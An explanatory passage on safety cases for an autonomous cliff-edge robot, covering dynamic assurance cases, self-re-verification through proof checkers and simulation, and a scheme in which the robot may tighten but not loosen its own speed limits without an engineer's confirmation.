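Safety cases can also change as new data arrives. Leahy and colleagues describe a proposal for "dynamic assurance cases", which keep a system's requirements linked to information that may change after deployment. For the cliff robot, the link could be a formula that calculates the speed limit from the latest brake test. The approver can check the formula beforehand, which makes this much like a predetermined change plan. But new data can change only the numbers in the argument, so brake tests can't add something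 the argument omits, such as dust sheets.

Leahy and colleagues go further and suggest that a system could re-verify itself, for example by running more simulations when it learns something or moves to a new place. They also raise the objection that somebody must then verify the re-verifier. The chain of checkers could end with a program that checks proofs, because such a program can be far simpler than the software the proofs are about. Engineers could verify it once and keep it fixed while everything else changed.

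That answer works less well when the re-verifier relies on simulation. If a robot moves to a depot with a rougher floor but its simulator still models the old one, it can simulate thousands of stops and every result will be wrong in the same way. The robot would need new measurements from an independent source, such as a technician with a tape measure.

A self-assessing machine is much easier to justify if it can only tighten its own operating limits. If it tightens them by mistake, it usually just gets less work done, though stopping can be dangerous in places such as tunnels, whereas loosening them by mistake could send it over an edge. The navy could let the robot lower its own speed limit whenever its brakes weaken, and require an engineer to confirm the repair before the limit is raised again.
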